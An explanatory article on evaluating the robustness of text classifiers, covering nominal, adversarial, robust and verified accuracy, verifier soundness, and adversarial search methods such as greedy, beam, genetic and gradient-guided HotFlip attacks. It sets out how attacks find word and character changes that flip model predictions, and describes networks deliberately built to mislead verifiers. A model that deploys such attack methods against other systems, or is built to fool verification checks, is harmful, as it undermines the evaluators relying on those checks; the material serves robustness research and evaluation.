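# Measuring the robustness of language-processing models: nominal, adversarial and verified accuracy, and exhaustive search

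## The four scores and what each one measures

A language-processing model is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone alters its input text in ways that should not change that answer. Researchers have measured this mostly on classifiers, which assign each text one label from a fixed list, and their scores can differ by tens of percentage points on the same model. For example, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) discusses a classifier that correctly labels the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." as negative. HotFlip, a program that searches for the character swaps most likely to mislead a model, was allowed up to three typos and found none that changed the prediction, but the single typo "sern" for "seen" makes the model label the sentence positive.

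Huang and colleagues found that typo by testing every altered version of the sentence that their rules allowed. Each letter could change into only one other letter, a neighbour on an American keyboard. The sentence has 26 letters, so there are 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, for a total of 2,951.

This sentence counts as a success under nominal accuracy, which is the share of unchanged test examples that the model gets right. It also counts as a success under adversarial accuracy, which is the share that the model gets right and for which a given search, here HotFlip, found no damaging change. It counts as a failure under an exhaustive oracle, which runs the model on every allowed version, because at least one version changes the answer. Verified accuracy, also called certified accuracy, requires a mathematical proof that no allowed version changes the answer,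 so the sentence counts as a failure under that score too.

### Definitions and formulas

A model in this setting is a function that takes a text and returns one number, called a logit, for each possible label. The model predicts the label with the largest logit. Test example i consists of a text xᵢ and its correct label yᵢ. The perturbation set B(xᵢ) contains xᵢ itself and every altered version of it that the evaluation allows. For the film-review sentence, this set has 2,952 members. The set's size depends on the kinds of change the evaluator permits and on the perturbation budget, which is the largest number of words or characters that may change in one input.

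The specification is the property that must hold for every member of the perturbation set. Huang and colleagues require the correct label's logit to be at least as large as every other logit. A counterexample is a member of the set that violates the specification, such as the version with "sern".

A specification can also constrain the model's confidence. In *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020), Welbl, Huang and colleagues studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They required that deleting words from the premise never raise the model's confidence in its original prediction. A model can meet this requirement even when its prediction is wrong, so they counted an example only if the prediction was also correct.

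The formulas below include the same condition. For N test examples, each score is an average of ones and zeros:

- nominal accuracy = (1/N) Σ Cᵢ, where Cᵢ = 1 if the model predicts yᵢ on the unchanged text xᵢ
- adversarial accuracy = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ, where Aᵢ = 1 if Cᵢ = 1 and the search found no counterexample in B(xᵢ)
- robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ, where Rᵢ = 1 if Cᵢ = 1 and B(xᵢ) contains no counterexample
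- verified accuracy = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ, where Vᵢ = 1 if Cᵢ = 1 and a verifier, the program that attempts the proof, certified that B(xᵢ) contains no counterexample

In every other case the value is zero. Evaluators want to know robust accuracy, and the exhaustive oracle computes its exact value when it finishes, but often it cannot finish. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let every word of a film review change to a similar word and counted a median of 10³¹ possible versions per review.

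Robust accuracy depends on the worst member of each perturbation set, so an average over altered versions can't replace it. If the model gets exactly one of the 2,952 versions of a sentence wrong, accuracy averaged over the versions is 99.97%, but the sentence contributes zero to robust accuracy.

### Why the scores come in a fixed order

If an evaluator computes the scores properly, they always satisfy

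verified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ nominal accuracy.

The proof takes one example at a time. If Vᵢ = 1, the model is right on xᵢ and the verifier has certified the set. Provided the verifier never certifies wrongly, the set contains no counterexample, so Rᵢ = 1. If Rᵢ = 1, no search of the set can return a counterexample, so Aᵢ = 1. If Aᵢ = 1, then Cᵢ = 1 by definition. Hence Vᵢ ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Aᵢ ≤ Cᵢ for every i, and averaging over the same N examples preserves the order.

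Adversarial minus robust accuracy is the share of examples that have counterexamples the search missed. Robust minus verified accuracy is the share that is safe but unproved. When nobody can compute robust accuracy, adversarial accuracy still gives an upper bound on it and verified accuracy a lower bound, and Jia and colleagues report both scores for that purpose. For their best film-review model the bounds were 75.0% and 74.2%, which puts robust accuracy within 0.8 percentage points. The bounds can also be far apart. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, report that the robust accuracy of their ordinarily trained models under synonym substitution lies between 0% and about 50%.

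The order is guaranteed only if the scores are measured for the same model on the same examples with the same perturbation set, the set includes the original text, and the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that has a counterexample. Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions. A hypothetical evaluation of ten examples shows what goes wrong when they are not met.

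| Example | Right on original (C) | Search found nothing (A) | No counterexample exists (R) | Certified (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Suppose the search is slow and the evaluator runs it only on examples 1 to 5. Two of the five survive, so the evaluator reports an adversarial accuracy of 40%, below the verified accuracy of 50% for the full set. The adversarial accuracy is lower because the first five examples are harder than the rest, not because the search broke any example that had been proven unbreakable.

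Or suppose the evaluator searches all ten examples but leaves the two that the model originally got wrong out of the score. Seven of the other eight survive the search, so the score is 87.5%, which is higher than the nominal accuracy of 80%.

Both departures occur in *AdaptDel* (2025), which presents a classifier that votes over randomly shortened copies of the input. The certificates cover the full test sets, while the attacks cover 200 sampled texts from each. The paper also defines "robust accuracy" as the share of initially correct predictions that survive the attack, which is an adversarial accuracy with a smaller denominator. On film reviews, one attack lowered the model's accuracy from 86.0% to 66.0%. Under the paper's definition, robust accuracy is 66.0/86.0, or about 77%, which is some eleven points higher than the accuracy over all sampled texts. The attacked model also voted over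 100 random copies, compared with 4,000 for the certificates, because attacking the larger vote would have taken too much computation.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns about the same difference in denominators. Its attack and its certificate also measure the size of a change differently, so equal budgets allow different sets of changes. The paper therefore calls its comparison "a consistency check".

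Making an attack and a certificate use the same perturbation set can take deliberate work. Jia and colleagues started from an earlier attack that recomputed the permitted substitutes after each change, so a word could move further from the original with each replacement. They instead fixed the substitutes relative to the original text and allowed each word to change only once. Otherwise, the attack could have produced text outside the set that the certificate covers, and success on such text would not have contradicted the certificate.

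A model may mislabel an original sentence but, by luck, label every altered version correctly. If an evaluator scores only the altered versions and doesn't check Cᵢ separately, that sentence raises robust accuracy while lowering nominal accuracy. Certificates of stability can lead to a similar mistake. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its guarantee as an unchanged prediction, f(w′) = f(w), but an unchanged prediction can still be wrong. Such a certificate counts toward verified accuracy only for examples that the model also labels correctly.

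### Soundness, completeness and the direction of error

A verifier is complete if it certifies every input that has no counterexample. Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, because a program that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. The exhaustive oracle is both sound and complete when it finishes.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the proof method that Huang, Welbl, Jia and their colleagues all use, is sound but incomplete. It propagates a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. The final limits enclose every output that an allowed text can produce, along with some outputs that no allowed text produces. If everything inside the limits satisfies the specification, the proof succeeds. If some output inside the limits violates the specification, the proof fails, either because an allowed text produces a violation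 or because the limits are too loose, and IBP cannot determine which.

If the evaluator finds neither a counterexample nor a proof for a correctly classified input, that input counts towards adversarial accuracy but not towards verified accuracy. When a search misses a counterexample, as in row 9 of the table, Aᵢ = 1 although Rᵢ = 0, and adversarial accuracy comes out too high. When a proof fails on a safe input, as in row 10, Vᵢ = 0 although Rᵢ = 1, and verified accuracy comes out too low. Extra effort moves the two scores towards each other, because a search that finds everything an earlier search found, and more, can only lower adversarial accuracy, while a sound verifier that certifies more inputs can only raise verified accuracy. A model's developer therefore has an incentive to use a weak search, which can make the model look more robust than it is, but not a weak verifier. A high adversarial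 accuracy should come with evidence that the search was strong, and a high verified accuracy with evidence that the verifier was sound.

That evidence is harder to get than the word "proof" suggests. If a faulty verifier certified example 9 in the table, verified accuracy would rise to 60%, equal to robust accuracy, and the totals would still be in the expected order. Comparing certificates with attack results would not expose the error either, because the search found nothing on example 9.

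In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test cases of this kind. They trained 26 small networks, none of them for text, to behave well almost everywhere but fail at chosen points that strong attacks could not find. Most of the 206 planted counterexamples caused no false certificate, but three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, each certified some inputs that had a counterexample. The first two shared a library that treated two settings of a pooling layer as always equal and silently computed wrong limits when they differed. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

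Even when a verifier's code is correct, its proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds every number it computes. The rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one. They built networks that detect these details and change behaviour accordingly, and the networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the deception was deliberate, the result matters most for models from a supplier the evaluator does not trust. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates hold for the network in exact arithmetic and do not cover a deployed 32-bit version, although they rechecked most of the certificates with limits rounded outwards.

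### What nominal accuracy measures

Nominal accuracy measures average performance on text like the test set. If the test examples are a random sample of the texts the model will be given, the score estimates the probability that the model gets the next one right. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N) for an accuracy p on N examples. The standard model of Welbl and colleagues scored 77.22% on SNLI, an inference dataset with 9,824 test examples, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.8 points either way. The other three scores are also averages over a sample, so they have the same kind of error. On the 200 texts that *AdaptDel* attacks, a score of 66% has a margin of about 6.6 points.

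The estimate holds only as long as new texts resemble the test texts, including in their accidental patterns. Inference datasets have many such patterns. For instance, the paid annotators who wrote the hypotheses tended to use negation words such as "not" and "never" when they needed a contradiction. A model can learn this spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but is irrelevant to the task.

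*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) measures how accurate a model can be using such cues alone. A small language model trained on SNLI reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences. The same architecture reached 61.6% when trained on only the hypothesis, although chance is 33.3% and the task can't properly be done without both sentences. The paper proposes 61.6% as the baseline for judging other scores. This is a sensible correction, but it doesn't show how much the model trained on both sentences relied on cues.

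Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, approached that question by deleting every noun from the test items. This reverses the usual logic of a robustness test, because a human reader often cannot label what remains, and a model that still scores well must be using something else. They report the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps,

R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance).

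RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task, scored 87.8% on the inference dataset MNLI. With no nouns, it kept 72% of its margin over chance, which is an accuracy of about 73%. For RoBERTa and the large language models that answer directly, R ranged from 36% to 72% on MNLI. It fell to between 14% and 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which left fewer cues. The one model that reasoned before answering kept similar shares on both datasets, 43% and 38%, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

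To rule out memorised test items as an explanation for these results, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 new items that no model could have seen. After deletions, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on new items in MNLI's style than on new items without its cues. With nothing deleted, the same models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items, so they could also draw the inference without a shortcut. A high nominal accuracy on MNLI therefore does not show whether a model relied on the cues or drew the inference.

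Welbl and colleagues found a similar problem when they deleted words from a model's input. Their model was 86.4% confident that "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" entails "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting words from the premise raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the SNLI test set, a search could delete at least 78% of the premise words without lowering the model's confidence. This doesn't affect nominal accuracy, because the model still labels the unchanged texts correctly.

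Two DeepMind papers report nominal, adversarial, exhaustive and verified scores side by side for text. Huang and colleagues tested typos and synonyms. Welbl and colleagues tested deleted words, and ran the exhaustive check in full only on short sentences. Their models were small even for the time. Huang and colleagues used a shallow convolutional network, and Welbl and colleagues used an attention model that scored about 5% below the best SNLI results at the time. Both teams expected IBP limits to loosen as networks grow deeper, and the models that Xie and Alanwar certified in 2026 still had two layers and no pretraining.

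## Choosing which changes to the text count

Before computing any score except nominal accuracy, an evaluator has to decide which altered versions of a text belong in its perturbation set and what must stay true for all of them. With images, the evaluator can allow every change too small for anyone to see. But readers can see every changed letter in a text, so the evaluator has to decide which visible changes should not change the answer.

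### Four kinds of change

Synonym substitution replaces a word with one of similar meaning. Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered them by part of speech. One permitted swap changed "hollywood too rarely provides" to "hollywood too rarely gives", which flipped their classifier's label for the review from positive to negative. Another changed "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution" and also flipped the label, although few readers would accept "aloud" as a synonym there.

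Keyboard typos replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. In the same experiments, changing "choose your reaction" to "choose tour reaction" flipped a label. Two evaluations can both report robustness to typos but test different changes, because they can define typos differently. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, train classifiers to recognise the question "Are you a robot?" in its many phrasings. Their narrower typo rule never alters the first or last letter of a word, so it would permit "sern" for "seen" but not "tour" for "your".

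Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. "Are yovu a robot?", "Are you a robt?" and "Are you a ronot?" are each at distance 1 from "Are you a robot?". Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "rboot", is a common typo but counts as two edits, so a limit of one edit excludes it. The same limit allows "not" to become "now", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A rule that only allows replacements with neighbouring keys would forbid that change, because T and W are not next to each other on the keyboard.

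Word deletion removes words and keeps the rest in order. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" becomes "Can u tell if you are a chatbot?". Welbl and colleagues allow any subset of the words in the premise to be deleted, including most of them.

### Fixing the set of synonyms

Jia and colleagues give each position i in a text x its own set of allowed words, S(x, i), which always includes the original word. To build it, they start from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. They use vectors that earlier researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The candidates are up to eight nearest neighbours of the original word, within a maximum distance. A language model, which estimates how probable a passage is, then filters them. With six words of context on each side, a candidate stays only if

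log P(passage with the candidate) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5.

If the logarithm is natural, a swap may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable, so the filter removes only the oddest candidates. The perturbation set contains every text that picks one allowed word at each position:

B(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }.

There is no separate budget, and every word may change at once.

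These sets are fixed, unlike those in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues that Jia and colleagues adapted. In that attack, whether a word could appear at position 5 might depend on the word at position 4 and on which of the two changed first. Verifying a model against such sets would require finding every text that some sequence of permitted changes can reach. With fixed sets, the choices at different positions are independent, so a verifier can handle each word's options separately.

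Under this simplification, the filter checks each candidate with the surrounding words unchanged, so swaps that are tolerable alone can clash when combined. Jia and colleagues print one altered review in which "good cliched writing and bad cliched writing" has become "good corny writing and wicked corny writing".

If a model gave all linked synonyms the same vector, no swap could affect its output and no proof would be needed, but it would also be unable to distinguish some words with very different meanings. A word's neighbours have neighbours of their own, and after enough links the meaning is quite different. When Jia and colleagues followed every link in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 of them merged into one class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that can't tell these apart would be useless, even though it would be robust. Of the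 other 30,878 words, 79% had no neighbours at all.

A model can raise its certified score by relying on words that cannot change. In the film-review experiments, words missing from the synonym vocabulary had no substitutes, so training for certified robustness strongly favoured basing predictions on them. Jia and colleagues considered this a legitimate way to get a high certified score but not a sound strategy for robustness in general, and deleted those words from the reviews. Words in the vocabulary that have no neighbours cannot change either, so an evaluator should report how many words in a typical text can change.

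### What must stay true

For synonyms and typos, the usual specification is that the label must not change. It tests for over-sensitivity, in which a model reacts to differences it should ignore. It would be a poor requirement for heavy deletion, since a reader who loses most of a text may have good reason to change the answer. Welbl and colleagues instead test for under-sensitivity, in which a model fails to react when its evidence disappears. In symbols, their rule that deletion must never raise the model's confidence in its original prediction is

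P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ that deleting words from x can produce,

where ŷ is the label that the model predicts on the full text.

A fifth of SNLI test items could lose at least 78% of their premise words without the model's confidence falling. These items do not necessarily all violate the specification, because it allows confidence to stay the same. A heuristic search found these deletions, so an exhaustive search would find deletions at least as large.

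Whether the specification is fair depends on the example. Welbl and colleagues call it conservative because it doesn't require confidence to fall, let alone to fall steadily as more words are deleted. They acknowledge that the right response to a deletion is contentious, since removing a function word may matter little, while removing "not" can change the meaning completely. They also note that deleting some words should make the model more confident. Without "somewhat", the premise "The man is somewhat tired" better supports the hypothesis "The man is tired", so the model's confidence that the premise implies the hypothesis should rise. Such words are very rare in their datasets.

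A more serious objection concerns the label "neutral", which means that the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. If the premise is "A man in a suit walks past a restaurant" and the hypothesis is "The man is late for work", neutral is the right answer, and it is at least as clearly right when only "A man" remains of the premise. A careful reader could become more confident with each deletion, and the specification would count this as a failure. The specification is easier to defend for the other two labels, because implication and contradiction need support from the premise. Reporting the score separately for each label would show how many failures come from neutral examples.

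### When an allowed change alters the right answer

The label-must-not-change specification assumes that every text in the perturbation set has the same correct label as the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this fails. TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, took a review that praised a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" and changed the phrase to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's prediction switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, even though many readers would also judge the altered review to be negative.

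Such invalid changes affect every score except nominal accuracy. A model that correctly follows the new meaning is marked wrong by a search or an exhaustive check, and a sound verifier cannot certify it, so the scores are lower than they would be for valid changes alone. Verified accuracy still gives a lower bound on robustness to valid changes, because a proof for the whole set covers every part of it. Adversarial accuracy no longer gives an upper bound, because the counterexample found by the search may be invalid. Training against invalid changes also rewards the model for ignoring differences that matter. If the evaluator leaves valid changes out of the set, the scores overstate robustness to the changes a real attacker could make.

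Whether a change to the text is valid depends on the task. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from early modern English. Casadio and colleagues add "not" to questions about being a robot, since the negated questions are still on that topic. They don't negate medical queries, because "no pain when straightening knee" may need a different label from "pain when straightening knee".

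Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes made by two attacks preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but required each replacement word, and the sentence as a whole, to be much more similar to the original. They based the similarity thresholds on human judgements and added a grammar checker. They ran both versions against BERT, a language model from 2018, on three review datasets (IMDB, Yelp and MR) and on SNLI and MNLI.

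| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original rules | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, strict rules | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Attack success, original rules | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Attack success, strict rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

Attack success is the share of correctly labelled inputs that the attack causes the model to mislabel. For a model with a nominal accuracy of 90%, the two MR figures correspond to adversarial accuracies of about 12% and 80%, even though the model is the same. The lower success rates do not prove that the models were robust to valid changes, because strict thresholds also exclude some harmless swaps. Some of the remaining failures were clearly model errors. For example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" reversed one prediction.

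Loose rules can also make a search look better than it is. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than Alzantot and colleagues had, but the two attacks used different rules. When Morris and colleagues tested both searches under the same rules, Alzantot and colleagues' search did slightly better. Its success rate was 95.0%, against 91.1% for TextFooler's search, under TextFooler's rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict rules.

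In a later and larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants original reviews and successful adversarial examples from nine word-level attacks, and asked them directly for the label. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper treats the remaining 28.14% as changes in human understanding, but participants also disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points of it.

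For BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to propose words that fit the context, participants chose the expected label only 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A word that fits the context can easily be an antonym of the word it replaces. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below that for the original texts. Its ratings for meaning were mediocre, but an altered review can lose much of its sense and still be recognisably negative, and a specification about labels requires only that the label stay the same.

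The study also included Jia and colleagues' version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack. Participants gave the expected label to 84.2% of the texts it produced, again not significantly below the rate for the originals, which gives some support to Jia and colleagues' synonym sets. But the texts in the study had at most 50 words, and this attack could change no more than a fifth of the words in each. The certificates cover reviews of hundreds of words in which every word may change.

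Limiting how many words an attack can change does not ensure that the changes are valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and how often people chose the expected label. Automatic checks are not a safe substitute for human judgement either. A grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, whereas participants said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%.

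The problem can be worse for robust models, because a search keeps only the texts that change the prediction. If a model resists most valid changes, a larger share of the texts kept will be invalid. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a result that fits this pattern. Human judges found that 7% of the altered texts preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of these texts were aimed at a RoBERTa model that had already been adversarially trained. But the attack could delete words and choose substitutes without checking their meaning, which could also explain the result.

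Some recent evaluations use a language model as the judge. *LBA* (2026), which tests attacks that see only the model's predicted label, has GPT-4o assess the altered texts. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly. The five attacks scored between 60.6% and 66.2% on the paper's measure of preserved meaning, and between 28.4% and 38.0% on its measure of fluency. It is practical to have a model judge every counterexample, but people should still check a sample because altered text might mislead the judge too.

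An evaluator who finds invalid counterexamples should rerun the search with the invalid changes excluded, rather than count those inputs as robust. Suppose nominal accuracy is 90%, adversarial accuracy is 40%, and people reject two fifths of the counterexamples as invalid. Counting those inputs as robust raises the score to 60%, which may be too high, because the search stopped at the invalid counterexamples and might have found valid ones if it had continued.

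### Regions of numbers and real sentences

Some verifiers start from an embedding instead of a list of allowed texts. The embedding turns a sentence into a point with many coordinates, and the verifier proves that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in a region around that point. Most points in such a region don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap.

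They measured it on the robot questions and on a set of medical queries, representing each sentence as a point with 30 coordinates. They drew a cube around each point, containing every point whose coordinates all lie within ε of the sentence's own. They then generated altered versions of the sentences, with typos, deleted words and similar edits, and counted how many fell inside any of the cubes. The table gives the results with a verifier called ERAN.

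| Region around each sentence | Regions verified, robot / medical | Altered sentences inside, robot / medical |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box fitted to altered versions | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

The small cubes have a high verification rate but contain almost no text, only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences on the medical data. Cubes ten times as wide contain far more sentences, but in 30 dimensions they have 10³⁰ times the volume, and the verifier could prove little about them.

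In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) had reported the same problem with 384 coordinates. The largest cubes they could verify had ε = 0.001, while the closest sentences in their dataset were about 0.05 apart, so a cube around one sentence could not contain another.

For the last row of the table, the 2024 study embedded altered versions of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting points. These boxes did better than cubes of similar size on the robot questions and were far easier to verify on the medical queries. Marabou, a more precise verifier, raised the verified shares to 11.69% and 61.57%. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes, because the sentences used to test them were made with the same kinds of edit as those used to build them.

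A region can also contain a sentence that should have a different label. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If that sentence's point lies inside a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

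The IBP certificates of Huang, Jia and their colleagues avoid half of this problem, because their regions contain every text in the perturbation set by construction. They guarantee nothing about texts outside that set. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares two attacks on the same news story. One replaced "Congress" with "Senate", and the other inserted a word to make "Congress senate". A substitution certificate covers the replacement if "Senate" is among the allowed words. It cannot cover the insertion, however many synonyms it allows, because every text in its perturbation set has the same number of words as the original. This limits the guarantee in practice, since someone trying to get a message past a spam filter can add a word as easily as replace one.

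## Looking for failures with greedy and beam search

Adversarial accuracy depends on the search as well as on the model and the perturbation set. A text of W words with T permitted substitutes for each word has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Evaluators therefore use heuristic searches, which run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand versions and use the results to choose which to try next.

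### The four parts of an attack

An attack is a program that looks for counterexamples. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that builds every attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides whether an altered text counts as a success. In most attacks on classifiers, any wrong label will do.
- The transformation generates changes, such as replacing a word with one of its nearest neighbours among the word vectors.
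- The constraints reject some of the results, for instance those in which the new word is a different part of speech.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining texts to run the model on.

The transformation and the constraints define the perturbation set, and the goal function tests the specification. An evaluator can therefore change the search method and still estimate the same robust accuracy, but changing any other part changes the quantity being estimated.

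TextFooler, for example, searches greedily, replacing words with neighbouring ones that have the same part of speech and keep the overall meaning similar. When it changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", a BERT-based classifier went from 99% confidence in "positive" to 100% confidence in "negative".

### Search steps and query costs

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compare the main searches and count their cost in queries, where one query is one forward pass. All the searches rank altered texts by the same score,

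score(x′) = 1 − P(y | x′),

where P(y | x′) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y.

Greedy search runs the model on every text that differs from the current one by a single permitted change. It moves to the text with the highest score and repeats until the model gives a wrong label or no words are left to change. Each step takes up to W × T queries, and there are up to W steps.

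Beam search keeps the b highest-scoring texts at each step, where b is the beam width, and then tries every further change to each of them. Greedy search is beam search with width 1. A wider beam can keep a text that scores slightly lower than the best one after one change but leads to a higher score after two.

Word-importance ranking lets greedy search use fewer queries by deciding in advance the order in which to replace words. The program first measures each word's importance, for example by deleting the word and recording how much the score changes, which takes W queries. It then goes through the words once, from most to least important, and gives each one the substitute that raises the score most. It doesn't update the ranking along the way, even though one substitution can change the other words' importance. Half of the 16 attacks in TextAttack, including TextFooler, search this way.

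Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, 60 of them in Yoo and colleagues' experiments. In each generation it picks pairs of texts as parents, favouring those with high scores, and mixes the words of each pair to produce a child. It then replaces one randomly chosen word of the child with the best substitute. The highest-scoring text passes unchanged into the next generation.

Particle swarm search also works with 60 texts. It mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best version found across all 60. It tries every single-word change to a text before choosing one at random, so it needs the most computation of these methods.

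Both population searches make random choices and stop after 20 rounds, so two runs on the same model can give different adversarial accuracies. An evaluator who runs a search several times should count an input as a survivor only if it survived every run.

The table applies Yoo and colleagues' cost formulas to the 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word.

| Search | Growth in queries | Example |
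|---|---|---|
| Greedy with word-importance ranking | W · T | 100 |
| Greedy | W² · T | 2,000 |
| Genetic, population p = 60, g = 20 rounds | g · p · T | 6,000 |
| Beam, width b = 8 | b · W² · T | 16,000 |
| Particle swarm, p = 60, g = 20 | g · p · W · T | 120,000 |
| Every altered version | (T + 1)^W | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The formulas ignore constant factors. Greedy search, for instance, would try at most 1,050 texts here, because each word may change only once, which leaves fewer choices at each step. A program can also save queries by storing the model's output for every text it has tried. Morris and colleagues report that this alone made one genetic search five times as fast.

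When there are three or more labels, the highest-scoring text can fail to be a counterexample even though a lower-scoring one is. Suppose one altered text gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.35 and 0.25, while another gives the correct label 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The first has the higher score, but only the second is a counterexample. In the pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues print for greedy and beam search, the program checks only whether the highest-scoring text is a counterexample, so it could run the model on a counterexample and miss it. Checking every text that the model has already labelled avoids this and requires no further runs of the model.

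*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses a different score, the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability among the other labels. It gives a three-label example in which a beam search of width 2 fails using the correct label's probability but succeeds using this difference. With two labels, both scores give the same ranking.

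### Using gradients to choose changes

The searches above need only the model's output probabilities. An evaluator who has the model's parameters can also compute a gradient, the rate at which the model's loss (its error on the correct label) changes with each input number. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible character swap at once.

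They represent each character as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, holding a 1 for the letter that is there and 0 everywhere else. Replacing letter a with letter b at position i lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in the loss J is

∂J/∂xᵢᵇ − ∂J/∂xᵢᵃ.

One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, give these values for every position and letter. A beam search of width b with r swaps then needs about b · r forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact scoring would need about b · r · L · |V| forward passes for a text of L characters and an alphabet of size |V|. With 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and 20 swaps, the gradient method needs about 200 passes in each direction, while exact scoring needs about 2.8 million forward passes.

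Ebrahimi and colleagues tested beam search on a news classifier, using a beam width of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters in each text. In one story about South Africa, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. Beam search caused errors on more than 90% of texts, even counting only errors made with at least 90% confidence, and did better than greedy search.

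Unlike exact scoring, the gradient estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the text and that everything else in the text stays fixed, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. They think that neither assumption usually holds, although the searches often succeed anyway. HotFlip probably failed on the film-review sentence with "seen" because the estimate was inaccurate. A search that ran the model on all 26 single typos would have found "sern" at its first step, whatever its beam width. Roth and colleagues describe a compromise from earlier work that uses the gradient to shortlist changes and then runs the model on each one.

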